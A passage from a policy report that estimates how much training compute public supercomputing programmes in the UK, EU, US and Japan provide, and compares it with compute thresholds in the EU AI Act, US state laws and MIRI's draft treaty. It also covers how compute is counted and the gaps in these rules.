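The median is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The six projects total 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would only just have exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft. The projects used 81% of the node-days the programme could offer.

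The largest award probably went to Swallow, a family of Japanese language models that AIST develops with the Institute of Science Tokyo. Takano and colleagues name it as one of the main results of the earlier ABCI machines. At 40% utilisation, the award could have extended the training of a dense model with 70 billion parameters by about a trillion tokens:

6 × 70 × 10^9 parameters × 1.03 × 10^12 tokens = 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

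MIRI's draft would prohibit this kind of training above 10^23 FLOP, and four of the six awards exceed that level. The second-largest award is less likely to have produced a single large model, because it was meant to compare data and training settings.

Selected projects still had to buy their points. Public institutions paid a third less than companies. AIST's largest project cost 725,760 points, or 160 million yen, while ELYZA, a Tokyo company, paid 604,800 points, or 133 million yen, for an award little more than half the size. Both projects needed more than the 600,000 points that a group could hold at the time. AIST Solutions deducted points when a project made its reservation, so it must have either waived the cap or let these projects book in stages.

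### The Frontier AI Development Support Program

For fiscal year 2026, AIST Solutions planned a programme for general-purpose models with advanced reasoning abilities. It wanted projects that would keep improving a model over a long period, and it ruled out short experiments. ABCI's *Advance Notice* sets these conditions:

- The project must qualify for development acceleration use.
- It must use at least 32 nodes.
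- It must reserve them for at least 90 days in a row, in principle between 1 July 2026 and 30 March 2027.

The smallest project that meets these conditions is:

32 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 552,960 GPU-hours

552,960 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This minimum is 1.8 times the largest award of 2024 and more than half of all the compute the 2024 programme offered. OpenEuroLLM could have trained Prelude 9B on 32 nodes in about 62 days, which would have left four weeks for experiments or post-training.

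Projects get a 15% discount on reservations, which lowers the price from 270 to 229.5 points per node per day. The table shows what several project sizes would cost at 220 yen a point. A project that ran for the whole programme would last 273 days.

| Nodes | Days | GPU-hours | FLOP | Points | Cost, yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90 | 553,000 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 661,000 | 145 million |
| 41 | 90 | 708,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 847,000 | 186 million |
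| 32 | 273 | 1.7 million | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | 441 million |
| 134 | 273 | 7.0 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 8.4 million | 1.8 billion |
| 766 | 273 | 40 million | 5.7 × 10^25 | 48 million | 10.6 billion |

The smallest project falls 21% short of 10^24 FLOP. It could pass that level with nine more nodes, another 25 days, or 8-bit training that made the run 27% faster. If it used its hours to train an existing model further, it would reach nearly eight times MIRI's limit on post-training.

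Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 134 nodes for the whole period, or 17% of the machine. The number rises to 215 at 25% utilisation and falls to 108 at 50%. With only 90 days available, a project would need 407 nodes, more than half of ABCI 3.0. Even the full machine, running in 16-bit arithmetic, would provide less than 60% of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the end of March, so no project could reach it.

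Compute has become much cheaper for the programme's users at the same price per point, mainly because an H200 performs more than three times as many operations per hour as an A100. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about 185 million yen under the 2026 terms. In 2024, it would have cost a public institution 367 million yen and a company 551 million.

### How large a frontier project could be

AIST Solutions gives no maximum number of nodes in its advance notice. It might let one project use a large share of the machine, since a single team received 36 of the 120 A100 nodes in the 2024 programme. The same 30% share of ABCI 3.0 would be 230 nodes, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 159 days.

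ABCI 3.0 is very crowded, though, and 134 nodes is more than twice the number available to all groups combined for ordinary reservations under the latest user guide. The cost would also rule out most research groups. A start-up could enter only with public research funding, because the programme requires development acceleration use. A project of 32 to 50 nodes seems much more likely than one of 134. Fifty nodes running for the full period would perform 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

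There appears to be no public list of accepted frontier projects. The rules for development acceleration use require AIST Solutions to publish each project's name, organisation and results. Users must submit their fiscal year 2026 reports by 30 April 2027.

The smallest of these projects requires 661,000 points, more than the balance a group could hold in 2024, so either the cap on points must also have changed for these projects or they pay in instalments.

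A project could get less compute than the table shows. AIST Solutions had not set an application date when it announced the programme, and a project that began on 1 October would have only 181 days. That would lower the total for 32 nodes from 2.4 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. AIST Solutions may also cap the machine's power use, which slows the chips, and it offers no compensation.

Such power caps are a real possibility. NVIDIA rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so the GPUs alone could draw 4.3 megawatts. Takano and colleagues put the building's electrical capacity at 6 megawatts and its cooling capacity at 5.2 megawatts, and both must also serve the CPUs, storage and network. If a cap slowed the GPUs by 10%, the smallest frontier project would perform 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

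A project that needed more than nine months might have been able to rent part of ABCI instead. The 2024 terms let an organisation do this for its exclusive use under a contract lasting several years, with a separate cap on its points, which did not expire each March. A tenant would take a little over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP with 32 nodes, or about one year with 100 nodes.

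## How the four programmes compare

EuroHPC makes the largest awards of the four programmes. It gave one project 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the UK's ceiling, 29 times the largest award in Japan's 2024 programme and 140 times the Hubble award in the United States. The EuroHPC award is an eighth of the American threshold of 10^26.

In the table, "est." marks estimates of figures that the programmes do not publish. ABCI sells computing time and has no smallest award, so its first three rows cover the six large projects it accepted in 2024.

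| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^24 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, smallest route | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| UK, typical (est.) | 10,000 to 20,000 | 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 to 2.8% | 0.14 to 0.28% | 0.014 to 0.028% |
| UK, ceiling | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 200% | 20% | 2% |
| EuroHPC, smallest, on Leonardo | 5,000 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 0.26% | 0.026% | 0.0026% |
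| EuroHPC, typical language-model project (est.) | 130,000 to 200,000 | 1 to 2 × 10^23 | 10 to 20% | 1 to 2% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| EuroHPC, ceiling for companies on MareNostrum 5 (est.) | 4.07 million | 5.8 × 10^24 | 580% | 58% | 5.8% |
| EuroHPC, largest known | 8.8 million | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1,250% | 125% | 12.5% |
| NAIRR, a small research award (est.) | 5,000 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 0.22% | 0.022% | 0.0022% |
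| NAIRR, typical (est.) | 45,000 to 130,000 | 2 to 6 × 10^22 | 2 to 6% | 0.2 to 0.6% | 0.02 to 0.06% |
| NAIRR, largest well documented | 200,000 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| ABCI, smallest of 2024 | 54,000 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.024% |
| ABCI, median of 2024 | 400,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| ABCI, largest of 2024 | 968,000 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 43% | 4.3% | 0.43% |
| ABCI, minimum frontier project in 2026 | 553,000 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 79% | 7.9% | 0.79% |

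The small NAIRR award went to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes it as 5,000 hours on Lonestar. The table counts these as A100 GPU-hours, but if they were node-hours, the award would be several times larger.

The typical awards do not rank the programmes fairly because the figures cover different kinds of projects. The UK estimate covers every route, including short trials. The EuroHPC estimate covers only language-model projects, and the ABCI median covers only projects too big for the normal limits. The UK's call for large scientific projects offered 2.8 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the typical figure for either EuroHPC or ABCI.

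### What stops an award from growing

Several limits usually apply to a project at once, so removing the tightest one lets its award grow only up to the next. The table shows how large that increase could be if a programme gave one project everything the next limit allows.

| Programme | Tightest limit | Next limit | FLOP at the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK open access call | 1.4 million GPU-hours per project | call budget of 8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
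| EuroHPC, companies on MareNostrum 5 | 339,000 GPU-hours a month | about 490,000 a month for all companies (est.) | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| NAIRR, machines before Horizon | hours left after other projects | all of Vista for 12 months | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| ABCI, ordinary reservations | 32 nodes per group | 64 nodes for all groups, for 11 months | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Only the UK project would pass 10^25 FLOP, and it would have to take nearly the whole call budget. In the other three programmes, the whole pool is too small to reach that threshold, so raising a project's ceiling would not be enough.

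EuroHPC has also run AI calls in which the main limit on awards was a fixed pool of compute. For the November 2024 round, EuroHPC JU (2024) set aside about 1.07 million node-hours across six machines, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for all projects together. Proposals above a quality threshold received time in order of arrival. Even a project that received all the node-hours offered on Leonardo, the largest part of the pool, would have had only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

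ABCI is the only one of the four programmes where price is a major limit. At ABCI's discounted rates for fiscal year 2024, 1.4 million GPU-hours, the most the UK awards for free, would cost 290 million yen in the queue or 430 million yen with reservations. A well-funded company might find paying that easier than winning a competition, but a university group probably would not. Even a group with the money cannot buy time when ABCI stops selling points, as it did this October.

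### The reasons behind the limits

The four programmes' published reasons for limiting awards are fairness and scarcity, and none cites a training threshold. In the UK, the *AI open access call* says the usage quotas are meant to ensure "predictable and fair access for all users". *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says the whole programme is meant to ease an acute shortage of public compute. The NAIRR Pilot moves projects between machines according to availability, and ABCI halved its reservation limit because of congestion.

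EuroHPC's general conditions for users are light and do not depend on the size of the model. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, users commit to acknowledging the resources in their publications, contributing to events and submitting a final report.

Some rules even favour larger runs. UK assessors look for evidence that a project's progress depends on scaling up its compute, and ABCI's frontier programme sets a minimum size but no published maximum. It is therefore unlikely that either government is trying to keep public projects below a training threshold.

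The UK ceiling and EuroHPC's ceiling on MareNostrum 5 both fall below 10^25 FLOP, so officials could have had that figure in mind without saying so. But EuroHPC evidently calculated its limit as 12% of the machine, and it had already made an award above 10^25 FLOP by another route.

Such ceilings have little to do with the threshold, as an example from outside the four programmes shows. The US Department of Energy caps requests for its largest machines "to ensure equitable distribution", according to its Office of Science. An earlier version of the rule, also from that office, allowed a project to request up to a quarter of a machine's available hours.

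| Machine | Earlier cap, node-hours | FLOP | Current cap, node-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.5 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 million | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Aurora | 1.38 million | 9.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Frontier's cap fell from above 10^25 FLOP to below it, while Aurora's rose from just below to above.

Award ceilings that were set because compute is scarce can rise as supply grows. The UK's rose from 1 million to 1.4 million GPU-hours between two calls with the same budget. It would need to rise fivefold to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the government plans to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. EuroHPC's ceiling on MareNostrum 5 would need to rise by about 70% to reach the same level. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) forecasts a fivefold increase in European AI computing capacity from 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade.

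However, UKRI could use new machines to make more awards of the current size instead of larger ones, because UK start-ups alone have requested more GPU-hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

### How long each machine would need

Most of the main machines could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months or less if they ran nothing else. The times below assume the standard 40% utilisation and no interruptions.

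| Machine | GPUs | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (EuroHPC) | 23,536 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Horizon (US) | 4,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,128 | 48 days | 16 months |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 54 days | 18 months |
| Leonardo (EuroHPC) | 13,824 | 59 days | 19 months |
| LUMI (EuroHPC) | 11,912 | 63 days | 21 months |
| MareNostrum 5 (EuroHPC) | 4,480 | 65 days | 21 months |
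| Dawn (UK) | 1,024 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Vista (US) | 608 | 16 months | 13 years |

The main obstacle to reaching 10^25 FLOP is therefore that hundreds of projects share the machines. Hardware is also an obstacle at 10^26 FLOP. Only JUPITER and Horizon could reach that level within a year, and a government would have to exclude every other user for months. JUPITER would need 20 months to match Grok 4's training compute, and Isambard-AI would need more than seven years.

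### The same GPU-hours on newer chips

An award of a fixed number of GPU-hours provides more compute when the programme installs faster chips. A GPU-hour on a Blackwell chip provides eight times as many FLOP as one on a standard A100, which is two generations older.

| Award | On A100s | On H100-class GPUs | On Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground, 5,000 GPU-hours | 2.2 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
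| UK ceiling, 1.4 million | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| EuroHPC ceiling for companies, 4.07 million | 1.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| EuroLingua-GPT, 8.8 million | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

If EuroHPC offered its present ceiling of GPU-hours on Blackwell chips, a company could pass 10^25 FLOP with about 70% of the maximum award. The UK ceiling would reach only half that threshold.

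Programmes do not necessarily award fewer GPU-hours when they move to faster GPUs. UKRI kept the same hours in its two smallest routes when it moved them from Dawn to Zenith, whose GPUs are about three times as fast. A ceiling set as a share of a machine, by contrast, changes with the number and speed of the machine's chips. If a centre replaced its GPUs with half as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast, a 12% share would contain half as many GPU-hours but 25% more FLOP.

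### What the EU's gigafactories would change

The EU is planning AI gigafactories, which are data centres several times the size of its largest public AI machines. Private companies will lead them, and EuroHPC and national governments will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists "large-scale frontier AI training" among the gigafactories' purposes and allows for up to seven sites.

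EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) gives preliminary figures for the minimum sizes in H100 equivalents. The table adds how long one site would need to reach each threshold.

| Site | Minimum size, H100 equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first phase | 25,000 | 12 days | 117 days |
| Large, first phase | 40,000 | 7 days | 73 days |
| Medium, second phase | 75,000 | 4 days | 39 days |
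| Large, second phase | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Four medium and three large sites would have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. EuroHPC's four main GPU machines together are about as fast as 38,000 H100s.

Much of this capacity will serve paying customers. Public money can cover at most a third of the investment in computing equipment, so suppose the public also gets a third of the computing time. On a large site in the first phase, that share would provide 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If one project could receive 12% of that share, its award would be 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. An award of 10^26 FLOP would take 60% of the year's share in the first phase and 24% in the second.

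The second phase depends on money from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. For the first phase, bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026 and bids for the medium sites are due on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC expects the winning sites to begin operating within 18 months of selection, so researchers may not get time on them before the second half of 2028.

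The planned access rules include security checks on who uses the machine. Users would have to come from approved countries, and any high-risk access from elsewhere would need EuroHPC's permission. The preliminary terms do not mention the size of a training run.

### Completed training runs for comparison

Four finished models show what awards of this size can produce. The FLOP figures for the first and last models come from applying the standard conversion to their GPU-hours, and the figures for the other two come from model size and training tokens. The ceiling columns compare GPU-hours.

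| Model | GPU-hours | FLOP | Relative to the UK ceiling | Relative to EuroHPC's ceiling for companies | Share of Grok 4's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 2.1 million | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Apertus 70B | over 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 4.4 × 10^25 | 22 | 7.6 | 9% |

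Apertus is the closest comparison, because its developers trained it on a public supercomputer, Switzerland's Alps. It is a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025):

6 × 70 × 10^9 parameters × 15 × 10^12 tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the run took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours on GH200s. At 40% utilisation, 6 million hours would have produced 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run achieved 30% at most. They describe interrelated faults in drivers, the network and storage as the job grew to 4,096 GPUs. If Isambard-AI also ran at 30% utilisation, it would need 72 days to reach 10^25 FLOP instead of 54.

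The Apertus team also tried 8-bit arithmetic. Throughput rose by about 26%, but after some 300 billion tokens the model's prediction error jumped, and the team went back to 16-bit.

The Swiss centre could support such a large run because it chose to prioritise the project. At its peak, the job used 4,096 GH200s, or 38% of those on Alps, and engineers temporarily moved extra nodes to the project to meet its release deadline. The developers originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and extending the run raised the total by two thirds. The same number of GPUs would be three quarters of Isambard-AI's total and 17% of JUPITER's.

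DeepSeek-V3 needed less than half as many GPU-hours as Apertus. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million hours for the full training on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but slower links between chips. That total is within EuroHPC's ceiling for companies, but the run would take more than eight months under MareNostrum 5's monthly quota. DeepSeek completed the main stage in under two months on 2,048 GPUs.

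The model's design suggests that DeepSeek's figures are plausible, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges that some people have doubted them. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the main stage ran at 35% of the hardware's 16-bit peak, an ordinary rate. Another calculation, in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million hours.

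OpenAI's gpt-oss took even fewer hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). A company with the largest EuroHPC award would therefore have enough hours for a training run the size of either gpt-oss or DeepSeek-V3. It would still have to match the developers' skill and data, and it would have fewer hours left for experiments.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more GPU-hours than any award in the comparison provides. It used nearly four times the GPU-hours in the UK's whole open access budget and three and a half times those awarded to EuroLingua-GPT. Isambard-AI would need about eight months to supply that many hours, and JUPITER would need 55 days. Llama 3.1 405B is a 2024 model, trained with about an eleventh of Grok 4's compute.

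## When one award is only part of a model's training compute

A team can use several public awards to train one model, add compute from its own cluster, or start from a model that someone else has trained. An award of 2 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore be only part of the compute behind a model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU and the American states apply their thresholds to a model's total training compute, whereas MIRI's draft treaty limits the compute used in each training run.

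### What counts towards the total

The EU counts compute differently for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 indicator of a general-purpose model, a developer adds up only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it must also include compute from other work meant to make the model more capable. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission sorts the main kinds of compute for the 10^25 threshold as follows.

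| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, the long first run on a large body of data | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including data the team then discards | yes |
| Training weights that the team merges into the model or uses as its starting point | yes |
| Generating training data that is public | no |
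| Training a "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | no |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | no |
| Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments | no |

Whether a team publishes its data can matter a great deal. Suppose it uses an open model with 405 billion parameters to write 1 trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 9 billion parameters on them. Writing takes only a forward pass, which costs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token:

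writing the data: 2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

training on it: 6 × 9 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The team's total is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it keeps the data private, and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth as much, if the data is public. The Commission makes this exception for public data because nobody may be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data. In both cases, the team can leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

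The Commission considers that a model begins with its large pretraining run. Any later training by the same developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model, even after release. Partners in a consortium therefore cannot restart the compute count by taking turns training the model. A new pretraining run from scratch, such as the one EUROPA plans, starts a new count. The EuroLingua-GPT award should therefore not count towards EUROPA's total, even though Fraunhofer IAIS takes part in both projects.

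California and New York have a simpler rule. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the 10^26 operations in both acts include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". A model can therefore cross the threshold after its original training run has finished. According to Morrison Foerster, the count in New York's RAISE Act covers the original run and any later changes to a "preceding foundation model". This suggests that a team modifying another developer's model must add its own compute to the original total.

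The first version of New York's act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute its own training used. The legislature removed that clause in the amendments the governor signed in March 2026.

MIRI's draft has no rule for adding up compute across separate runs. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and the article that sets the limits applies them to each run. A team could try to split a prohibited run into several smaller ones. Inspectors might treat a chain of linked jobs as one process, and could refuse approval for any part above 10^22 FLOP. Smaller parts need no approval under the draft, so a clear rule on linked runs would make the limits much harder to evade.

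### Adding up several awards

The next table shows how many awards of a given size one model would need to pass 10^25 FLOP if the team spent every hour on training it. The times assume that each award starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| Award | FLOP per award | Awards needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC ceiling for companies on MareNostrum 5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2 | 21 months |
| Horizon ceiling | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3 | about 17 months |
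| UK open access ceiling, six-month awards | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6 | 2.5 to 3 years |
| EuroHPC science ceiling on MareNostrum 5 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 20 | nearly 10 years |

Five UK awards at the ceiling would come to 9.97 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Few teams would want to keep training one model for three years, because better methods would soon make starting over more attractive. Two large awards in a row, or several at the same time, are more realistic.

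The programmes' published rules leave room for both, as the table below shows.

| Programme | Further awards | Several machines |
|---|---|---|
| UK AIRR | one 50% top-up on the two smallest routes; repeat Gateway applications must stand alone | the latest open access call offered only Isambard-AI |
| EuroHPC | company calls are always open; users report after each allocation | one per Fast Lane award; OpenEuroLLM has four through strategic access |
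| NAIRR | no limit on the combined request in the 2024 rules | yes, if the project needs them |
| ABCI | groups can buy more points while sales are open and book one reservation after another | does not apply to ABCI 3.0 |

The EuroHPC JU FAQs on the AI Factories do not mention a limit on repeat awards. The NAIRR Pilot FAQs do not mention renewals, but they give distributed learning, in which several sites train a model together, as a good reason to request more than one machine. None of these rules involves adding up the compute that has gone into one model.

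Parallel awards can contribute to the same model even if the machines have no fast connection between them. A team could train two copies of a model on different data, one on each machine, and then average their weights. It could also generate private training data on one machine and train the model on the other. In either case, the team would count the compute from both machines under the Commission's guidelines.

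Suppose a British start-up wins the largest EuroHPC award on MareNostrum 5 once that machine reopens to large projects, then wins three UK awards, and uses all four for one model.

| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Large Scale, 12 months | 4,068,000 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| UK open access, at the ceiling | 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| A second UK award at the ceiling | 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
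| A third UK award | 200,000 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |

The award that takes the model past the threshold is the smallest of the four. If UKRI looked only at that award, it would see less than 3% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Whether the total passes the threshold also depends on utilisation, because at 35% it would be only 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

As the model's provider, the start-up would have to keep track of the total compute. The Commission expects providers to estimate this total before pretraining begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must still monitor their actual and expected compute for as long as they develop the model. The two weeks for notifying the Commission would start when the start-up could reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. That could be the day it won the last award, or earlier if it had planned the whole series from the start.

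### Spending an award on an existing model

Suppose a university team wins the UK's maximum award of 1.4 million GPU-hours and uses it to train Llama 3.1 405B further. Meta released the model's weights in 2024 and put its pretraining compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The standard conversion gives a higher figure, 4.4 × 10^25, for the GPU-hours used, so utilisation was probably about 35%.

The award provides 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 820 billion tokens:

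6 × 405 × 10^9 parameters × 820 × 10^9 tokens = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The finished model's training compute would total about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU's threshold, although the award alone is only a fifth of that threshold.

#### The EU's one-third rule

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is using more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this figure and describes such cases as exceptional.

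For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The university's award is about a sixth of this threshold, so the team would not become a provider. The team would need 8.9 million GPU-hours to exceed the threshold, which is more than the whole compute budget of the UK call and slightly more than EuroLingua-GPT received.

If the team cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it must instead use a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that 10^23 FLOP was still the indicator for general-purpose models in July. The next table applies the rule to several possible starting models.

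| Starting model | Original FLOP | Limit for a modification | H100-class GPU-hours to reach the limit | Would the UK's maximum award exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8.9 million | no |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 million | no, by about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 770,000 | yes |
| Prelude 9B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 130,000 | yes |
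| Unknown, with systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | no |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 | yes, 60 times over |

Whether a start-up crosses the threshold can therefore depend on whether the model's training compute is known. If it is unknown and the model poses no systemic risk, a Rapid Access award and its top-up could be enough to cross the substitute threshold. But that threshold applies only if the team cannot estimate the training compute, and the number of parameters and training tokens is usually enough for an estimate.

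The same award creates duties for a team that modifies Prelude but not for one that modifies a much larger model. The Commission's reason is that training on a given amount of text takes more FLOP on a larger model. The UK's maximum award would therefore change Prelude 9B far more than Llama 3.1 405B. It is enough compute to train Prelude on about 37 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as in its original training, but Llama on only 820 billion.

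If the team did become a provider, it would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the starting model had systemic risk, the modified version would count as a systemic-risk model too, and the team would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The one-third rule can leave a gap when the starting model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. For example, if another team uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The team does not become a provider, because its modification used less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer never crossed the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could still intervene, since the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change.

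The guidelines also do not specify whether a team must add up the compute it uses for several modifications of the same model. The Commission's broad view of what belongs to one model suggests that it should. If so, a team could use six of the UK's maximum awards to modify Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a provider, but a seventh would make it one.

All of this depends on guidance that a court could overrule. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the guidelines are not legally binding, but they reflect how the Commission interprets the act and will guide its enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

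#### The same project under other rules

MIRI's draft would prohibit the project, because Llama 3.1 405B predates the treaty and the award is 20 times the draft's limit on post-training. The team could use only about 70,000 of its 1.4 million GPU-hours in one run, enough for 41 billion tokens, and would need approval to use more than 7,000. If the team used the full award without authorisation, the treaty would presume the team was trying to create superintelligence.

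The two regimes give opposite answers because the EU limit grows with the starting model and MIRI's does not. The Commission wants to know whether a modification is large enough to make whoever modifies the model responsible for it. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from substantially improving powerful models whose weights are already public. They see a more powerful starting model as a reason for concern, but under the EU rule it lets a team do more further training without becoming a provider.

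The modified model's 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP is 40% of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California and New York, and reaching 10^26 would take more than 30 further awards of the same size. If the starting model had already exceeded 10^26, however, even a small award might produce a modified frontier model. Neither law firm mentions an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, and Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the acts apply to them.

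### Does training compute still indicate capability?

Even a correct total may be less informative about a model than it used to be. Some near-frontier models of 2025 needed surprisingly little training compute. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss 120B. The higher figure is half the EU's threshold and a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

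Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and this progress can come in jumps, which makes any fixed threshold harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. A public award too small to train a notable model could therefore still provide enough compute for the experiments behind a better training method.

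Distillation is a more direct way around a threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of its teacher's training compute. Epoch AI also lists synthetic data and reward models among the methods that compute-based policies overlook. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to generate private data, but they leave out reward models and the teacher's training.

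Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three other ways a team with little compute can benefit from other developers' work: finding better algorithms and data faster than larger labs, copying those labs' innovations, and using their models, for example to write training data. Developers use most of their research compute on experiments, unreleased models and other work before the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that a competitor that learns what worked could therefore reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. The competitor's training total would not include the earlier experiments it relied on.

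Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with a modest amount of compute. DeepSeek built R1, which reasons at length before it answers, by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Based on estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the extra training took roughly 10^24 FLOP, or about half of the UK's maximum award, though the estimates are too rounded to give more than an order of magnitude.

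Finally, developers can improve a model's answers by letting it use more compute for each one, and the training total does not include this compute. If the university team used its whole award to run Llama 3.1 405B, it could generate at most about 2.5 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation. None of that compute would count towards any training total unless the team trained a model on the output.

#### The case for keeping thresholds

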